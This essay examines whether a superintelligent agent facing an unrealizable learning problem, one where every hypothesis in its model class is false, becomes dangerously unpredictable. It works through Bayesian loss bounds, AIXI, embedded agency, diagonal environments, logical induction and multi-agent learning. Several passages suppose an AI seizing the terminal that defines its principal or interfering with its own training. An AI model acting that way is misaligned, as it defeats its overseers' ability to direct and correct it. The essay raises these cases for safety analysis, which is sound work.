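# Unrealizable learning problems and the predictability of superintelligent agents

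## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A learning agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its surroundings and shifts its confidence among them as it observes the results of its actions. The learning problem is realizable if one of those hypotheses is true and unrealizable if all of them are false. In an unrealizable problem, the agent can at best arrive at a hypothesis that is wrong in some tolerable way. The distinction comes from statistics and learning theory. It matters in AI safety because some of the strongest theorems about idealised agents assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. That assumption may fail for a real machine, which would have to learn about a world that contains people and the machine itself.

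In a post of 15 May 2026, Cole Wyeth argued from this that every exact statement of how a machine should relate to the person it serves is wrong, and that a superintelligent agent that has to learn under such a statement looks dangerously unpredictable. The post is titled *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, where RL is reinforcement learning, the training of an agent by rewards. Wyeth is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, advised by the theorist Marcus Hutter, and works on the mathematics of ideal agents.

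### How the argument runs

Wyeth describes alignment as the problem of building a particular person's preferences into a machine that is smarter than she is. He calls that person the principal. Over the whole post, he argues that so many proposals have failed because an agent competent enough to learn what its principal wants is also competent enough to interfere with its own training. The claim about unrealizable problems is a smaller part of this argument, and it appears in one paragraph about the most direct proposal, which is to write the right relation between human and machine into the machine before training begins.

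Wyeth starts the paragraph with the difficulty of definition, pointing out that nobody can write a formula for a given human being. A designer can more simply define the principal as whoever has access to a certain terminal, but then the machine may seize the terminal and become its own principal. "Agent" is no easier to define, since humans do not perfectly maximise any utility function and, in his view, do not perfectly match any mathematical object of reasonable size. Elsewhere in the post, he says the most compact specification he knows is to point a brain scanner at the right person and run the scan. Her own brain would then define her preferences, but he thinks that scanning technology is decades behind AI.

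Wyeth infers that all attempts at a precise statement are misspecified. His examples are assistance games, in which the machine infers a human's reward function from her behaviour, and computational superimitation, a newer scheme. In the same sentence, he concludes that "a superintelligent agent which faces an unrealizable learning problem seems dangerously unpredictable". He moves from "misspecified" to "unrealizable" without arguing that a misspecified statement must produce an unrealizable learning problem.

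None of this is a theorem, and Wyeth does not present it as one. He hedges the claim with "as far as I can tell" and "seems". He allows that a clean mathematical specification may exist, and says the difficulty is knowing that one has found it. He ends the post by regretting that it is not more technical. He also describes his posts in general as exploratory. In academic papers he tries to make claims he can stand by in ten years, whereas he writes posts partly to change his own mind, and the discussion afterwards often changes it again. From the claim he concludes only that the target of alignment is hard to write down. He then asks whether a machine could learn it instead, as machines learn to recognise cats without anyone having defined a cat.

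Two replies under the post bear on the paragraph. One commenter objected to the demand for a formula, arguing that language models already handle human languages, so a short English phrase can serve as a pointer to a person. Developers who train a model against a written set of principles rely on this. Wyeth agreed that it could be useful but warned that reinforcement learning may shift the language the model uses towards whatever earns reward. In the other reply, the researchers developing computational superimitation said they hope to build a superintelligence on that theory, but only after they have reduced its assumptions to a simple core, tied them to what other sciences know and tested them on scaled-down models. Both replies concern whether the relation can be stated adequately. Neither addresses the step from an unrealizable problem to unpredictable behaviour, which can't be tested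 until some terms are defined.

### Agents and their hypotheses

In the standard formal setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation, often with a reward. The environment is just a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given everything that has happened so far. A model, or hypothesis, is a candidate for that rule.

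Before any data arrive, the agent assigns each model a weight. These weights are its prior. After each observation, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. The model class is the set of models whose prior weight is above zero. A model outside the class can never gain weight, however well it would have predicted, because zero multiplied by any probability is still zero. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay on the research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the ability to check for such zeros as one of the benefits engineers get from probability theory, because the zeros show what a system cannot learn.

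A learning problem is realizable when the agent's model class contains the true environment, and unrealizable otherwise. "Misspecified" describes a model class or a single model rather than the problem. A misspecified class omits the true environment, which makes the problem unrealizable.

Models can be wrong by very different amounts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the average log-probability that a model loses per observation compared with the true distribution. For a true distribution $\mu$ and a model $\nu$ it is

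$$D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum_x \mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)},$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 0.7. The loss is ½ ln(0.5/0.7) + ½ ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087 nats a toss. A model that puts heads at 0.501 loses about two millionths of a nat.

Theorists often use Hutter's AIXI as the extreme case of a capable agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, describes it as a Bayesian agent with a universal prior over all computable environments, which chooses its actions to maximise expected future discounted reward. A universal prior gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate, and more to those with short programs. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which applies the same mixture of programs to a stream of data, and then searches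 possible courses of action for the one with the best expected return. Both the prediction and the search are incomputable, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), which treats AIXI only as an ideal, so neither can run on a real machine. Because AIXI is incomputable, it is also missing from its own class of computable environments, which becomes a problem when the world contains a second AIXI.

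### What the agent gains when the truth is in the class

Suppose that the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, with prior weight $w$. The agent predicts with a mixture $\xi$, the average of all its models weighted by the prior. For a sequence $x_{1:n}$ of $n$ observations,

$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n}).$$

No term in the sum is negative, and one of the terms is $w\,\mu(x_{1:n})$. The mixture therefore gives every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that the true environment gives it. Dividing and taking logarithms yields

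$$\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\le\ln\frac1w .$$

Averaging the left-hand side over the sequences that the true environment produces gives the KL divergence of the mixture from the truth over all $n$ observations, which equals the sum of the expected losses at each step. The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the agent's total expected loss is at most ln(1/w), however long it observes. The same argument holds when the models take the agent's actions as inputs.

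The ceiling is low even when the prior weight is tiny. A prior weight of 2^-100, roughly what a universal prior would give to a program 100 bits long, limits the total expected loss over all time to ln(2^100), or about 69 nats. At most 693 observations can therefore ever carry an expected loss of a tenth of a nat or more. *On the Computability of AIXI* reports a similar bound on the number of mistakes. If a predictor that already knew the truth would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E + O(√E), so the additional errors from not knowing the truth at the start grow no faster than the square root of E.

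An agent with a misspecified model class has no such bound on its loss. If its only model is a coin with heads at 0.7, its loss passes 69 nats after about 800 tosses of a fair coin and keeps growing at the same rate forever. An agent whose only model is a coin with heads at 0.501 would need about 35 million tosses to lose as much. The bound fails for both agents because the truth has weight zero and ln(1/w) is infinite, but for most purposes nobody would notice the second agent's error. The bound's failure is therefore a weak basis for any conclusion about danger, which also depends on how far the best available model is from the truth and what consequences the difference has.

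Even in the realizable case, the bound covers only predictions along the history that the agent actually produces. An agent may learn to predict the results of its actions perfectly and remain ignorant about everything it never tries. Trying everything is not a safe solution, because in some environments an agent can explore enough to guarantee eventual optimality only by making catastrophic mistakes, as Wyeth notes in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*. The bound also holds whatever the agent's goal is, including when the agent works against its principal.

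### Two failures under one word

That last point is where Wyeth's step from "misspecified" to "unrealizable" needs care, because it runs two different failures together.

One is a failure to represent the world, where the true environment lies outside the agent's class, perhaps because the agent is too small to hold it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) informally surveys what makes good reasoning hard to formalise for agents that are part of their surroundings. One obstacle it lists is that such agents must rely on models that fit inside the world they model. A model that takes up only a small part of the world will leave out most of the world's detail. AIXI avoids the problem only because it stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to prove that the failures people commonly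 ascribe to AIXI as a part of the world do occur. It concentrates on a variant of AIXI that models both its actions and its observations as data from the universal distribution.

The other failure can occur in an agent that predicts the world very well. Suppose its designers have defined the principal as a certain terminal. The agent may predict who will sit down there, what she will type and what will happen if someone cuts the cable, all within its 69 nats. It cannot learn from these predictions what the terminal wants, because a terminal does not want anything. Wyeth raised this point in March 2026 in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, where he wrote that work on assistance games tends to treat principal and agent as basic items of the theory. He argued that this hides the theory's biggest open problem, which is to say what the utility function of a terminal embedded in the world would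 be. More data cannot settle that question, because it has no true answer. Better predictions may even make matters worse if they show the agent more ways to satisfy the definition literally, such as seizing the terminal.

Whether the wrong definition also makes the learning problem unrealizable depends on what the agent uses the definition for. In an assistance game, the machine typically has a formula that links each possible reward function to the behaviour of a human who has it. If real people do not fit the formula under any reward function, the machine's joint class of worlds and rewards excludes the truth, so the problem is unrealizable in the strict sense and Wyeth's inference holds. But a designer could also let the machine predict human behaviour by whatever method works best and use the definition only to mark whose wishes count. Then every prediction might be realizable even though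 the definition is wrong. A richer model class would not correct that error, although it would help a machine that represents its world badly.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

The other loose word in the claim is "unpredictable". In its most familiar sense in this field, it means that an observer cannot foresee a better player's exact moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, explains that anyone who could foresee exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. He calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and distinguishes it from the surprises that a less competent program can produce by searching among options that humans seldom consider. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the idea into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict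 a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof rules out only exact and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts may still beat chance, and observes that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win, even though they did not know its moves. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought that much about a world run by superintelligences could be predicted from the values of their creators. How much greater intelligence matters also depends on the game. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because the human can play perfectly too.

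So Vingean unpredictability is compatible with complete safety. It arises whenever an agent is better than its observer in a rich enough domain, whether or not the problem is realizable, so it cannot be what Wyeth's claim adds. An observer of Deep Blue can predict the likely result because she knows that it aims to win and that it plays chess well. If a superintelligence has no true model of its world, she can no longer assume that it will act competently, and if nothing fits its definition of the principal, she cannot tell what it is aiming at either. The remaining meanings of "unpredictable" all concern this inability to predict the result, and later sections test them.

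The first possible meaning of "unpredictable" is that no theorem ties the agent's behaviour to its goal. This is a claim about current mathematics, and a new proof could make it false. It follows almost directly from unrealizability, because any theorem that relies on the ln(1/w) bound then no longer applies. It is also little reason for alarm, since nobody has proved much about most working software and a good deal of it behaves well.

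A more worrying case is one where the agent's behaviour depends on small details of its prior or of the data it happens to see first. Two agents with the same goal and nearly the same starting point could end up with opposite policies. This can happen even without a misspecified class. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with a badly chosen universal prior, AIXI may follow a fixed policy, such as always taking the same action, because it judges every experiment too risky and so never collects the data that would correct it. AIXI scores the maximum on the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which adds up an agent's rewards across all computable environments, but the measure weights those environments by the same prior, so AIXI gets the maximum score even when the prior is bad. Wyeth describes a related case in a comment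 under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. AIXI has to learn how its rewards arise, and a false hypothesis with too much prior weight could leave it with a lasting and deranged belief about what produces them. His claim of May 2026 would therefore hold in this sense only if an unrealizable problem made an existing sensitivity worse or removed some remedy for it. Someone who knew the prior and the data exactly, and had the computing power to run a copy of the agent, would still forecast its behaviour correctly, but someone who knew only its goal would not.

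Finally, the agent's behaviour may never settle. It could rely on one wrong model for a while, then on another, changing its policy each time without approaching any limit. An overseer can wait for a merely sensitive agent to settle, then test it and expect the results to hold as long as its surroundings stay the same. If the agent never settles, a test shows only how it behaves during the phase in which she ran the test.

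## Checking what limited computation leaves out of the model class

A real computer has finite memory and takes time for each step, so an agent that runs on one can use only a fraction of the models that AIXI considers. There are several arguments that the true environment can never be among them. These arguments depend on different assumptions about the world, and some don't apply to every agent.

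### An agent that is part of what it models

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* gives the simplest argument, which is about size. A physical agent is part of its environment, so to model the environment completely it would also have to model itself completely. A complete model of itself would take up as much room as the whole agent, leaving none for the rest of the world. A Bayesian learner has to hold many candidate models of the world at once, so an agent that cannot store even one complete model cannot do this with complete models.

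The argument rules out a full-scale replica of the world inside the agent, but not a short description of the world. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule fits in a line or two of code, yet patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, including one that amounts to a learning agent. If our universe had equally brief laws and a simple starting state, an agent inside it could store both and have plenty of memory left. Demski and Garrabrant grant this. Such an agent might know the true physics and initial conditions and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

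That knowledge would be of little use for Bayesian learning. If computing the probability of the latest observation from the laws of physics takes longer than the agent will exist, the agent can never update the model's weight. So the size argument establishes only that the agent has no exactly correct model that it can also use.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version. Its environment can run any algorithm and applies the same local rule everywhere, as the Game of Life does. The agent is a machine that this rule runs inside a finite region. Its capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state, so some sequences of inputs and outputs are impossible for it to produce, whatever program it runs.

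### A learner too expensive for its own class

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents without a correct model, starts from a related argument called irreflexivity. Suppose a learner considers every model that can produce its next prediction within a million steps of computation. Comparing these models requires predictions from all of them, which takes far more than a million steps. The learner therefore needs too much computation to belong to its own model class, and so does any environment that contains the learner, or a similar machine, as a working part. Raising the limit to a billion steps also slows the learner, so it exceeds the new limit too. AIXI's absence from its own model class is the limiting case.

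A designer could try to avoid this limit by dropping the million-step rule and picking a small class by hand, including one computationally demanding model that contains the agent. But running that model means running the agent, which means running the model again, without end. Reflective oracles (hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult them) break this loop in theory by randomising. Alternatively, there may be a shortcut that computes the combined prediction of all the models without running each one. The next argument holds even if such a shortcut exists.

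### The environment that outputs the opposite

Take any program $p$ that reads a finite string of bits and always returns a guess at the next bit. It may be as clever as anyone likes, with unlimited time and memory. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), constructs a sequence that defeats it:

$$x_1=1-p(\text{empty string}),\qquad x_{n+1}=1-p(x_1x_2\ldots x_n).$$

At each step, the environment runs $p$ on everything so far and outputs the opposite bit, so $p$ is wrong every time. The sequence is nevertheless computable, because a program can generate it by running $p$ and flipping the answer. It is also simple, because its shortest program is longer than that of $p$ by at most a fixed constant, the length of the instructions for flipping.

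The same problem arises if the predictor $p$ outputs probabilities instead of guesses. The environment can estimate these probabilities by simulating $p$, then output whichever bit $p$ gives the lower probability. Legg notes that $p$ then does no better than random guessing.

The result bears directly on the model class. Suppose that the agent is Bayesian and can compute its mixture prediction $\xi$. The less likely bit never has a probability above one half, so after $n$ bits the mixture has given the sequence a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. Now suppose that this environment was in the class with prior weight $w$. The environment is deterministic and gives its own sequence probability 1, so the mixture must give that sequence at least $w$. Together these yield

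$$w\le \xi(x_{1:n})\le 2^{-n}\quad\text{for every } n,$$

which is possible only if $w=0$. With a weight of $2^{-100}$, for example, the contradiction appears at the 101st bit. Every Bayesian agent that can compute its own predictions therefore leaves out at least one computable environment, and no choice of prior avoids this.

Legg also builds a predictor that learns every sequence generated by programs of up to $n$ bits and is only slightly longer than $n$ bits itself. It contains the number of those programs that keep producing output forever, and it runs them all in parallel until that many have produced enough bits to compare with the data. No predictor that learns the same sequences can be much shorter. Any such predictor fails to learn its own diagonal sequence, so the shortest program for that sequence has more than $n$ bits, and the predictor is at most a constant shorter than that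 program. The same reasoning holds when complexity includes running time, because flipping a bit adds almost no running time.

So a learning algorithm that covers a great deal has to be complicated. Legg adds that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical study of such algorithms. The mildest reading of Wyeth's "unpredictable" is that no theorem ties the agent's behaviour to its goal. Because of this limit, some of the missing theorems may be impossible to prove.

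None of this shows that our world is the diagonal one. An environment can defeat a predictor this way only if it runs the predictor, or at least sees its forecasts before acting. The weather does neither, but a trader who owns a copy of the agent's program and bets against its forecasts does both, and so can a tester who searches for inputs on which the agent fails. Publishing a forecast makes it even easier for an opponent to defeat the predictor. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a map of an unfinished road, whose builders see the map and then deliberately build the road differently.

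One can therefore check whether anything in a particular agent's surroundings has access to its program or forecasts, enough computing power to use them in time, and a reason to make the forecasts fail. If nothing has all three, the diagonal argument gives no reason to think that the actual environment is missing from the model class, though the other arguments may. Greater intelligence offers some protection because few rivals could run a superintelligent agent, but a copy of the agent could, and so could whoever controls the hardware on which copies run.

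### What a Bayesian agent keeps when the truth is missing

The mixture that AIXI uses for prediction can learn any sequence with a computable source. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that anyone who calls this method universal must hold that people will only ever encounter sequences with a computable source, a claim that is hard to evaluate. A more modest reading drops the claim about nature and compares the mixture only with prediction methods that somebody could develop, which must be computable.

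Demski and Garrabrant read AIXI in this second way, treating each hypothesis as an expert that the agent trusts to some degree. The ln(1/w) bound limits how much more the agent loses than an expert with weight $w$, and it holds even if every expert is wrong.

It covers only prediction losses. *Embedded Agency* says that without a true hypothesis, the posterior can oscillate forever, the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may all be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant also note that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, and that it is unknown whether AIXI acts well without it.

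### Older standards for limited agents

Bounded rationality is the study of decision-making under limits on computation, memory and time. Some of its proposals are much older than the worry about realizability, and they avoid needing a correct model in quite different ways.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms, which he meant for what he called small worlds. A small world describes a situation using only the distinctions relevant to the choice at hand. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs only "rain" and "no rain". The theory works as usual within a small world, but its user has to judge by some means outside the theory whether that world leaves out something important.

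Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, in which the agent deliberates until it finds an option that reaches a preset level of aspiration and then stops. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit this work with describing many real decision-makers but say that no general prescription came out of it. Their own standard is bounded optimality, which judges the agent's program instead of its separate decisions. For a machine $M$, a class of environments $E$ and a utility function $U$, the boundedly optimal program is

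$$\ell^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell\in L_M}V(\ell,M,E,U),$$

where $L_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run and $V$ is the expected utility of running one of them. The best program might contain no model at all. If the environments are simple enough, a table of stimuli and responses could win.

To find that program, however, the designer must know which environments to prepare for and how likely each one is, so the designer now faces the realizability problem instead of the agent. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) make a similar objection in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They add that boundedly optimal programs are hard to design in general, and that the designer may face the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent.

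### Beliefs that no quick trader can exploit

Limited computation causes trouble in mathematics even for an agent with no doubts about the physical world. The agent may accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether some distant digit of π is odd. *Embedded Agency* explains that ordinary Bayesian learning fails here because no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis. As the agent conditions on one proved statement after another, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling.

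*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes an alternative that treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Every day, the agent posts a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence in a growing list of mathematical sentences, while a theorem prover slowly proves more of them. A trader is any polynomial-time rule for buying and selling at those prices. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market.

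This criterion weakens the classical requirement that nobody can make a sure profit from an agent's beliefs. The agent only has to withstand traders whose strategies can be computed quickly, and a computable procedure can achieve this. The guarantees for beliefs are strong. The agent's prices converge to limits that obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the agent comes to expect them to be true, often well before it has proofs. If no fast rule can predict a series of digits better than chance, the agent's probabilities for the digits converge to their frequencies.

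The theory is less useful for forecasting what a particular machine will do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of the computation a given task needs.

It also doesn't settle how the agent should act. To pick the action with the highest expected utility, the agent must use its probabilities to estimate what would follow from each action. But an agent that knows itself well may be nearly certain which action it will take, and then it has no sound basis for estimating what would follow from the others. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, the probability of any result given that it takes the ten is zero divided by zero. The agent could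 then keep falsely believing that the ten is worthless, because it never takes the ten and so never finds out otherwise. Occasional random actions would keep the probability of every action above zero. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that this would work but find it unsatisfactory to require a rational agent to randomise.

### Hypotheses about what to do

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by using hypotheses that recommend options instead of describing the environment. Their agent faces a series of choices. In each round, it picks an option, states an estimate of that option's reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option for each round and a promised reward for taking it.

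An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. In the long run, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. And if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against that hypothesis. The agent gathers this evidence by following the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and adding up the reward minus the promised reward from each. This total must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

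An auction makes this computable. Each hypothesis has an account, and the highest bid decides the agent's choice in that round. The algorithm subtracts the promised reward from the winner's account and adds the actual one, so hypotheses whose promises are too high run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances so that it can keep bidding. In one version, the hypothesis numbered $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowances then add up to infinity over time, while the total given out per round shrinks to zero.

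The learner needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, it does need more time than its hypotheses. This theorem extends irreflexivity to learners that don't model their world at all.

The agent is guaranteed a minimum average reward in the limit. If in every round it could quickly identify an option that pays at least some known amount, its average reward will in the limit be at least the average of those amounts. The same holds for options whose payoffs look random to a limited reasoner. For example, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a bet on a distant binary digit of π, with a later digit each round. If it cannot predict the digits, it learns to take the bet when the payment is below one half.

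A boundedly rational inductive agent can even handle a diagonal environment. Suppose that one option always pays one half, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the consequences of its beliefs would know its own choice and so prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option almost every time.

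This leaves open questions about action that matter a good deal for safety. The criterion considers only the reward in the current round and ignores how a choice affects later rounds. It also requires the agent to experiment. Suppose a hypothesis always recommends that a machine wipe its own memory and promises a reward of 1. As long as the agent's own estimate is usually below 1, it has to test this hypothesis infinitely often, because each test can lower the hypothesis's record by at most 1. The mathematics assumes that there is always another round, but a real machine might be unable to continue after the first test.

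The criterion also doesn't always determine what the agent will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 2/3, mutual defection pays each 1/3, and lone defection pays 1 to the defector and 0 to the other. Oesterheld and colleagues show that two of their agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives both players more than the 1/3 each could secure alone. They might almost always cooperate, or each might be the lone defector in half the rounds, for an average of 1/2 each. An observer who knew only that both agents were rational in this sense could not predict which pattern they would settle into.

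### The big world hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers reached the size argument from a practical direction. Khurram Javed of the University of Alberta proposed the big world hypothesis in a seminar talk in March 2023, and he and Richard Sutton published it in 2024. Amii (2023), the Alberta institute that hosted the talk, describes the hypothesis as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the best policy. The claim is empirical and, unlike the diagonal argument, does not assume an opponent.

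*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 thesis, reports Javed and Sutton's argument that faster computers would not make the big world hypothesis false, because more computing power also lets machines sense the world in finer detail, so the problem grows along with the agent. The thesis presents a competing view of the future, the platonic representation hypothesis, on which large models trained on enough data converge on a shared picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator should transfer to the real world without further learning. The thesis does not report a test between the two hypotheses.

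When a world is too big for an agent to learn completely, the agent may do best to keep adapting, retaining what is useful now and discarding the rest. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) criticized existing tests of this ability for relying on unnatural changes in the data. They proposed that a better test should ensure that every agent is limited by its finite capacity and that every agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

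Lewandowski and colleagues formalised this with a quantity they call interactivity, which measures how much an agent's past behaviour helps to predict its future behaviour, when that future behaviour would be complex without the past. They proved that an agent maximising a computable version of interactivity meets both conditions. They also trained neural networks on this objective. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear (ReLU) units failed to sustain interactivity and produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks sustained it, and their interactivity rose a lot with extra layers but only slightly with extra width. The paper's main text plots these results but gives no scores.

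The experiment provides little evidence about big worlds, because its agent observes only its own actions. The theorem's second condition also comes more from the objective than from the world. Interactivity compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen one, so it is zero by construction once learning stops. An agent with an ordinary goal might do well with a fixed policy. Still, the nonlinear networks' failure suggests that the usual architecture may be poor at continual adaptation, which is a problem if the big world hypothesis is right.

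Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, studied a simpler case in which the cost of being small has an exact formula. The agent tracks a changing quantity from noisy observations and may retain only a limited amount of information about the past. If it retains $b$ bits, its long-run squared error is

$$M+4^{-b}(\Sigma-M),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the error of an agent that remembers nothing and $M$ is the error of one with unlimited memory. (The paper writes the same expression with natural logarithms.)

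Suppose the quantity keeps nine tenths of its value from one step to the next, and the random shocks to it and the observation noise each have a variance of 1. The error is then 5.26 with no memory, 1.76 with one bit, 0.67 with three bits and 0.60 with unlimited memory. For a single quantity of this kind, a very coarse memory is almost as good as a perfect one. However, this agent knows the true dynamics and lacks only memory, so the formula shows only how little error forgetting adds in that case. An agent with wrong dynamics might do much worse.

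### When a coarse model is enough

For many decisions a coarse model is good enough, so it doesn't matter that every exact model is missing from the class. Engineers, for example, build sound bridges without modelling atoms. Suppose the agent's estimate of each plan's value is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The plan it ranks highest is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best plan, since at worst it has overrated the first by $\varepsilon$ and underrated the second by $\varepsilon$. If the best plan beats all the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, the agent picks it despite its errors.

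The condition has to hold for every plan the agent considers, not just typical ones, because an agent that searches for the highest estimate tends to choose plans it overrates. A more powerful search examines more plans and is more likely to find ones that the model badly overrates, so a coarse model that works well for a weak agent can fail for a stronger one.

Long plans are also harder. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of an error at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 1% chance of at least one error in ten steps and a 63% chance in a thousand. These errors do no harm where they fade, as in the example from Wen and colleagues, where each step shrinks any disturbance to nine tenths of its size. Where small errors grow, or where success depends on a detail that must be exactly right, such as a password, a coarse model may give no useful guidance.

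A coarse model can leave out something the principal cares about. Wen and colleagues show how an agent should divide its memory among several independent quantities. Suppose that perfect memory would remove 4 units of error from one quantity and 0.1 from another. By their rule, the first gets all the memory until its remaining error has dropped to 0.1, which takes about 2.7 bits, so an agent with only two bits will ignore the second quantity completely. That is the correct decision under its loss function, but it is bad for a principal who cares a great deal about the second quantity and failed to give it enough weight.

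Capable agents do seem to need reasonably good models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier proof that anyone who can query a sufficiently general agent can reconstruct an approximate model of its world from its choices. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of planning the agent's goals require, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times the depth. This supports the objection, since an agent that succeeds at many long tasks cannot be wildly wrong about the parts of the world those tasks involve.

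But the earlier proof assumed a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out traps, which are actions whose bad consequences cannot be undone. Without traps, the agent can discover that its coarse model was wrong and try again, but if there are traps, the model has to be right about them before the agent has any experience of them.

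## Checking whether the model class can contain other learning agents

Other learning agents are especially hard to fit into a model class. Unlike a river, a rival trader forms beliefs about the agent by watching it, and he changes what he does when those beliefs change. A correct model of him therefore has to include his model of the agent, which may in turn include the agent's model of him. Two programs that each try to predict the other by running it will never finish, because each run starts another.

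The environment that always outputs the opposite bit needed access to the agent's program or forecasts and was designed to defeat them. The same problem also arises without hostility when two agents of similar ability are both trying to learn. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

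### Learning to play against learners

Game theorists met this problem before AI researchers did. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, she could gain at most ε by changing. Classical game theory assumes that rational players will be in equilibrium. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to start in equilibrium. If her opponent at rock, paper, scissors has mostly chosen rock, she might naturally choose paper, whereas in equilibrium she would choose at random.

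In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how such players could still end up near an equilibrium. In their setting, the same game repeats forever, every player sees all past moves and knows her own payoffs, and each plays the best reply to what she believes about the others. Her beliefs contain a grain of truth if she gives positive prior probability to the strategies that the others in fact follow. (Strictly, a little less will do: she must not give probability zero to anything that has a positive probability of happening.)

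The ln(1/w) bound applies again. If a player gives her opponent's true strategy a prior weight of one in a million, her total expected loss in predicting his moves is at most about 14 nats over an endless game, so her forecasts have to become accurate. Both players are then choosing best replies to nearly correct forecasts, so for any ε, play eventually comes to resemble that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

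Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players consider only "grim trigger" strategies. Each of these cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who is convinced that her opponent will start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, which is another strategy in the class. Her best reply is in the class whatever her prior over it, so two such players always have a grain of truth. The theorem guarantees that they reach an equilibrium, but whether they cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever depends on their priors.

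Leike and colleagues point out that the example fails if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, to the class. A player who thinks she may be facing tit-for-tat might find it worthwhile to cooperate again after both have defected, which neither tit-for-tat nor any grim trigger ever does. Her best reply would then be outside the class, and so would that of an opponent who reasons as she does.

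Putting every conceivable strategy into the class doesn't help either, because there are as many strategies as real numbers and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them. The theorem requires a class that is large enough to be interesting and still closed under best replies. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first nontrivial one.

### Matching pennies and two impossibility theorems

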